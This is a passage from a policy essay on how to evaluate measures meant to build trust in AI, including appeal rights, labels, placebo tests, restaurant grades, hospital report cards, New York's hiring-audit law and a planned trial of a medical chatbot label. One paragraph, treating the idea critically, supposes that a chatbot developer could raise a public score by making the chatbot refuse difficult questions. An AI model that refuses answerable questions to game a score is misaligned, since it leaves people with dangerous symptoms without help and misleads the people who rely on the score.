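The consultation also asked whether people agreed with the Commission's approach to identifying high-risk systems, without offering an alternative. Even so, only 39 per cent of the citizens agreed with limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk systems, compared with 55 per cent of businesses. The Act applies most of its requirements only to high-risk systems. The citizens were volunteers, so they may not have represented the public. The Commission could have learned more from a random sample with time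 to study the options.

Half of the participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 survey felt that decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, according to DIGIT, a technology news site.

Some evidence suggests that companies look more trustworthy when they listen to their customers. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked people to rate fictional companies. The descriptions varied in five ways, including whether the company took customers' feedback into account and whether it followed international, national or only its own standards. Transparency and concern for society, which included taking feedback, influenced trust most. Following outside standards also helped. The technology's reliability mattered less, apparently because participants assumed that it worked well enough.

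Any company can claim to listen, and the companies in this experiment were fictional, with no real products to improve. Participation does more good if a company or regulator must publish what people asked for, what it changed in response and why it rejected the rest.

### Complaints, appeals and human decisions

European law already gives people some ways to challenge a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally bars companies from making important decisions about people by purely automated means. There are exceptions, such as when a person explicitly consents, but the person can then usually contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The AI Act adds a right to complain to a national authority and, for many high-risk systems, a right to an explanation.

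An experiment on government decisions suggests that people care about being able to challenge AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) used short descriptions of decisions about tax, welfare and bail. Some participants read only about the benefits of using AI, while others also read about a risk, such as the difficulty of contesting a decision. Reading about the benefits alone raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Both fell when participants also read about a risk.

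That fall in trust seems reasonable, since a wrong decision is more dangerous when nobody can contest it. The experiment didn't test whether a working appeals process would restore trust.

Appeals can also improve decisions, but only a little if few people use them. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects 40 applicants. If four of them appeal and three succeed, the firm corrects three mistakes and leaves 37. It would correct more if it had to investigate whether each successful appeal revealed a fault that affected other applicants. Relying on appeals alone would also leave some groups out. Parker reports that people who expect AI to affect them badly, such as those with less education or less confidence online, also feel least able to influence how it is governed, so they may well be the least likely to appeal.

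A right to a human decision goes further, but people value some things more than human involvement. Horvath, James and colleagues, in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked 2,143 people in Britain to choose between systems for processing visas and parking permits. Human involvement made people more willing to accept AI, but accuracy and cost mattered more. According to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, participants also worried about human bias and favoured AI where they thought officials had too much discretion.

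An employer can also satisfy such a right in name only, by having someone approve whatever the software recommends. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs time to read the application and the authority to overrule the software. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the choice.

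Even a conscientious reviewer may be less accurate than the software. If the software is right about 85 of every 100 applicants and human reviewers are right about 75, having people make every decision would add ten mistakes per 100. But an applicant whose career gap the software misreads would be better off with a human. A right to human review after a rejection helps that applicant and keeps the software's accuracy for everyone else, provided the reviewer overrules the software only on good evidence that it was wrong.

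## How to test a policy, in experiments and after it becomes law

Governments have launched many measures to build trust in AI without checking whether they work. *What Is the Relationship between Trust and AI?*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that nobody had established a method for testing whether such measures build trust or make AI more trustworthy. But economists and doctors have tested similar policies for decades, and most of their methods can also be used for AI.

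### The basic test

The test needs both good and bad systems, so the evaluator first has to measure their quality. Half the participants, chosen at random, use these systems with the policy in place, and the other half use them without it. The evaluator records how often people rely on each kind of system. Then

effect = (reliance on good − reliance on bad, with the policy) − (reliance on good − reliance on bad, without it)

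Suppose that without a label, people follow the advice of good and bad hiring software equally often, 50 per cent of the time.

| | Reliance on good systems | Reliance on bad systems | Gap | Effect of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 50% | 50% | 0 | |
| Label on every system | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Label on good systems only | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 30 points |

If half the systems on the market are good and half are bad, labelling every system raises average reliance by 20 points, while labelling only the good ones raises it by 5. Anyone who measured average reliance would therefore choose to label every system, even though that label is useless. A label can also have an effect of 30 points without raising reliance, if people keep following good systems half the time but follow bad ones only 20 per cent of the time. When reliance starts close to 0 or 100 per cent, it has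 little room to move in percentage points, so the discrimination measure *d*′ is a better basis for comparison.

The study described in *Certified But Imperfect* crossed a certificate with a system's reliability in this way. The researchers gave certificates to reliable and unreliable systems alike, so they measured how people react to a certificate. The effect of a real scheme also depends on the issuer's mistakes. Let *h* be the share of good systems that get the label and *f* the share of bad ones that do. Let *L* be people's reliance on labelled systems and *U* their reliance on unlabelled ones. If people can't judge quality for themselves, then

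effect = (*h* − *f*) × (*L* − *U*)

A perfect issuer has *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, which gives the 30 points in the table. If people react to the label in the same way, an issuer that labels 90 per cent of good systems and 30 per cent of bad ones gets (0.9 − 0.3) × 30 = 18 points. An evaluator can therefore estimate a scheme's effect before the scheme starts, by measuring people's reactions in an experiment and the issuer's accuracy in a trial run.

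The crossed test needs about four times as many people as a test of average reliance. It compares four quarters of the sample rather than two halves, which doubles the random error, and halving that error requires four times the sample. An evaluator needs about 800 people who make one decision each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point change in average reliance, and about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-point effect in the crossed test.

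### Meaningless seals and empty explanations

A label may work only because it looks official. To test this, the evaluator can add a group that sees a placebo, such as a "Registered Digital Product" seal assigned to half the systems at random. If people rely on 65 per cent of the advice from systems with the seal and 45 per cent from those without it, an official-looking badge alone raises reliance by 20 points. The accurate label in the table raised it by 30 points, so only a third of that increase came from what the label certified. The accurate label would still help people as long as it was the only one on the market. But a vendor of bad software could get most of the same increase in reliance by designing its own badge, so the scheme would need legal protection against imitations.

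A placebo explanation is a sentence of similar length to the real one that contains no information, such as "This applicant scored 62 because her profile matched our criteria at 62 per cent". If it changes people's decisions as much as the real explanation does, they are reacting to the presence of an explanation or to the extra time spent reading, not to the explanation's content.

A 1978 experiment suggests that an empty explanation is less persuasive when more is at stake. The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was for five copies, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 94 per cent agreed when the person was in a rush, and 93 per cent agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies". When the request was for 20 copies, 24 per cent agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42 per cent agreed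 when the person was in a rush. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to test seals and explanations on decisions that people care about, such as choosing a cancer treatment, because a placebo that works on someone choosing a film may fail there.

### From the laboratory to the market

In Erlei and colleagues' artificial market, accuracy badges helped people enough to make up for a doubling in the share of bad systems. But the researchers had fixed the quality of every system in advance, so vendors could not respond to the badges by improving their products or by tuning them to the badge's test. Such experiments can show whether a label changes which systems people rely on, but not whether it changes the systems themselves. If a label led vendors to make their software more accurate without influencing buyers, the experiment would show no effect, and only a study of the real market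 could detect the improvement.

The most convincing field design is a randomised rollout. If a certifier can assess only 20 of 40 products in the first six months, it can draw lots to decide which go first and compare the two groups. The Gujarat trial of pollution auditors used the same principle. The main threat is that AI products change during the study for reasons unrelated to the policy. A vendor might switch to a much better model in the third month, and with only 20 products in each group, a few such updates could hide the policy's effect or create a false one. The evaluator should therefore record every version and retest the product after each update. Randomising by vendor is also safer than randomising by product, because a vendor with a product in each group may improve both.

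Laws often take effect in one place before another, without the places being chosen at random. Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences. In this invented example, one region has adopted a label for hiring software and its neighbour has not. The figures are the percentages of qualified applicants whom the software wrongly rejects.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
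| Region with the label | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Region without it | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| **Difference** | **2** | **−3** | **−5** |

The first region improved by 8 points, but its neighbour improved by 3 without the label, so the estimate of the label's effect is 5 points. This is right only if both regions would have changed by the same amount without the policy. Employers in the first region might have bought a new model sooner. Researchers can check whether the two regions changed by similar amounts in earlier years, and whether a third region shows a similar improvement when it adopts the label later. A harder problem is that vendors seldom write separate software for one region. If the label leads them to improve their product everywhere, both regions gain equally and the estimated effect is zero.

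Auditing compliance is cheaper and quicker than measuring a law's effects. Researchers take a sample of the firms that the law covers, look for the documents it requires and check whether they are accurate. An audit can't show that a law does any good, but it can show that firms are ignoring it, which makes any benefit unlikely. The main threat to an audit's accuracy is that outsiders may not know which firms the law covers.

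### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the results of their hygiene inspections, and inspectors began issuing grade cards in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Cities within the county could decide whether to make display compulsory, so the policy spread in stages. In the first three months, under 5 per cent of restaurants were in cities that had made it compulsory, but by the end of the year 80 per cent were.

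In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 of these restaurants using inspection records and tax data from 1996 to 1998. Compulsory cards raised hygiene scores by an average of 4.4 points. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. By the basic test, the revenue gap between A and C restaurants widened by 6.7 percentage points.

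The higher scores could have come from cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. After the cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to help restaurants that had just missed the grade. They therefore turned to an outcome inspectors didn't control, hospital admissions for illnesses usually caught from food. In 1998 these fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent in the rest of California. In a fuller analysis, with other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, they estimated that compulsory cards had cut admissions by about 20 per cent.

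Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates the researchers identified. Ho and colleagues were designing a randomised trial of grades around Seattle when they began to doubt the finding. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed cases of illness.

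The longer record showed that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. Contaminated eggs had caused one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which was fading when Los Angeles introduced the grade cards. The outbreak was mainly in southern California, so the rest of the state was a poor comparison. Neighbouring Orange County was a better one because it had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades. The table uses Ho and colleagues' figures for salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

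| | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (new grades) | 20.0 | 16.1 | −3.9 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 20.3 | 12.0 | −8.3 |
| **Difference** | **−0.3** | **4.1** | **+4.4** |

Taken literally, these figures imply that the grades caused 4.4 extra cases per 100,000 people, which is hardly credible. Data from one neighbour and one year are too limited to support a conclusion, but changing the comparison reversed the sign of the estimated effect.

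Ho and colleagues also applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its grading policy, so the method should have found no effect. Instead, it estimated a fall in admissions of about 24 per cent, close to its estimate of 27 per cent for Los Angeles with the same data. Anyone using difference-in-differences can run this kind of check, called a placebo test.

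Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the fall in Los Angeles was large compared with central and northern California, though not clearly different from the fall in the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have led restaurants in neighbouring counties to improve too. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, because the effect they suggest, though possible, doesn't explain why illness began to fall years before the grades, or why cases fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles.

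Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that customers responded to the grades still stands. They also did not show that grades fail to prevent illness. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and a few outbreaks can account for most of them. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that study designs good enough to avoid false alarms could not have detected even a substantial effect. An evaluator who judged an AI law by counting rare disasters would have the same problem.

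Grades also have to be accurate. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's earlier study of over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious weaknesses in how grading worked in practice. In New York, inspectors differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

A later study in San Francisco measured how disclosing hygiene scores affected both customers and restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores on the review site Yelp reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to high-scoring ones. An alert shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor hygiene reduced it by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that they improved their hygiene.

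### Hospital report cards

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar reports in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were. Several studies of New York credited the reports with dramatic improvements in care.

Most of this research covered only patients who had the operation. A surgeon's results can improve because the surgeon operates better or because the surgeon turns away patients who are likely to die. Statistical adjustment removes the advantage of turning patients away only if the records include everything the surgeon can see. In the invented example below, the adjustment misses how ill the 200 sickest patients are, and surgeons stop operating on them when the reports appear.

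| | Before the reports | After the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 800 healthier patients, all of whom have surgery | 8 | 8 |
| Deaths among the 200 sickest patients | 20 (with surgery) | 40 (without surgery) |
| **Published death rate after surgery** | **28 in 1,000, or 2.8%** | **8 in 800, or 1.0%** |
| **Deaths among all 1,000 patients** | **28** | **48** |

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by studying elderly patients who had heart attacks as well as those who had bypass surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so patients usually go to the nearest hospital and the hospital can't choose them. The researchers used national records from 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

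The reports did help some patients find a suitable hospital. More of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complicated cases, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*. Bypass operations became more common but shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. Overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

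Doctors' own accounts are consistent with this. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said that because of the reports they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues' own study covers two states and a few years, though, and hospitals may have made later improvements that took time to save lives. It also assumes that nothing else changed the care of heart patients in those states at the same time.

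Developers could select cases too. If a public score for medical chatbots covers only the questions a chatbot answers, its developer can raise the score by making it decline difficult ones. Some refusals are wise, but a person with an unusual and dangerous symptom may get no help. The evaluator should follow everyone who asks a question, as Dranove and colleagues followed everyone with a heart attack.

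### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The law doesn't require a tool to pass, but its supporters expected publicity and the risk of discrimination claims to push employers towards fairer tools.

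In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections.

| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
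| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

The roughly 95 per cent of these employers with no public report may or may not have been breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these conditions. An employer with no report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has done anything wrong. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the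 law did not apply to them.

The published audits are also a poor guide to bias. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If software selects 50 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below that line, but the published audits may leave out the worst results. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall short and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. Employers have good reason to hide a bad result, because the city's fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a much more expensive lawsuit.

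More audits have appeared since, though not many. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies.

The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. All 32 had already published audits, so the review left out the employers most likely to be ignoring the law.

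The department mostly waited for complaints, and few came. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by a consultancy that advises employers on these audits. Even if the hotline worked perfectly, applicants who didn't know that software had rejected them wouldn't know to complain.

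The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has become more aggressive in general under Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026. If that extends to hiring software, figures from before and after 2026 will reflect quite different levels of enforcement.

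One side effect of the law is that some employers have avoided the tools altogether, as Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the people who screened them instead were fairer than the software, and the law does not require audits of those people's decisions.

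None of this evidence shows whether applicants in New York are better off. The city could have made that easier to find out by requiring every large employer to state in a public register whether it uses hiring software and for what. Researchers would then have known which employers to study. They could also have sent pairs of fictional applications, identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's sex or race, to employers in New York and another city before and after the law began. If the gap in responses had narrowed in New York, with no similar change in the other city, that would have been evidence that the law worked.

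### A plan for a label on medical chatbots

Suppose a health ministry wants to introduce a label for chatbots that advise people about their symptoms. It should hire an outside team to test the label, because an evaluation must be independent to be credible. It should also publish the team's plan before any results come in. Otherwise, the ministry could pick whichever outcome looked good.

The main outcome is how much the label widens the gap between people's reliance on good and bad chatbots. The team also records how many people make the right final decision (stay at home, see a doctor or go to hospital) and how many follow advice that could kill them.

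To estimate the quality of chatbots, doctors write 300 cases that no developer has seen, and three other doctors agree on the right advice for each. A refusal counts as a failure if a sensible doctor would have answered. If a chatbot gets 85 per cent of the cases right, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The team then chooses five clearly better and five clearly worse chatbots and uses a fixed version of each. With only one of each kind, a difference other than quality, such as a friendly manner, could decide the result.

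The experiment has 4,800 participants, chosen to resemble the public. Each imagines having the symptoms in one case, asks a chatbot for advice and decides what to do. The team pays participants who make a good decision, and afterwards tells everyone what the right advice was.

| | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 800 people | 800 people |
| The real label, on the chatbots that passed the issuer's assessment | 800 people | 800 people |
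| A meaningless seal, on half the chatbots at random | 800 people | 800 people |

Groups of this size give the team about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 10 points. The team names three subgroups in advance: people over 65, people who find reading difficult and people who have never used a chatbot. If it searched through 20 subgroups afterwards, it would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. In a subgroup that makes up a quarter of the sample, the team can detect only effects of about 20 points or more, so it should recruit extra people from any group it is most worried about.

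Two weeks later, some participants learn that a labelled chatbot has missed a heart attack. They then work through another case with that chatbot or with a different labelled one. They should rely less on the chatbot that failed. If they don't, the label is keeping people's trust in a dangerous product. If they also abandon labelled chatbots that work well, a single failure could ruin the scheme. The team repeats the exercise after telling participants that the issuer has withdrawn the label, to find out whether they take notice.

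To learn whether the label improves the chatbots themselves, the ministry needs a field trial. Suppose 40 developers apply with one chatbot each. The ministry draws lots to decide which 20 the issuer assesses first, and the team tests all 40 on new secret cases every month and after every update. If the change in accuracy varies between chatbots with a standard deviation of 8 points, the trial can detect an average difference of about 7 points between the two groups. Developers on the waiting list may start improving their chatbots early, which would make the label look less effective than it is, so the team also needs scores from before the ministry announced the scheme.

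Finally, the ministry commits to a verdict for each possible result. It has decided that an effect of less than 10 points would not justify the scheme's cost. The experiment's margin of error is about 7 points either way.

| Result of the experiment | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is at least 10 points, and the whole range is above zero | 12 points (5 to 19) | The label helps people choose which advice to follow |
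| The whole range is below 10 points | 2 points (−5 to 9) | The label fails as a guide for users |
| Anything else | 8 points (1 to 15) | Undecided, so the team recruits more people |

A label that fails as a guide might still benefit patients if the field trial shows that it made chatbots at least 7 points more accurate. The ministry could then keep the assessments and stop advertising the label. But if people who see the label are clearly more likely to follow advice that could kill them, the ministry should withdraw the label, even if surveys show the public likes it.
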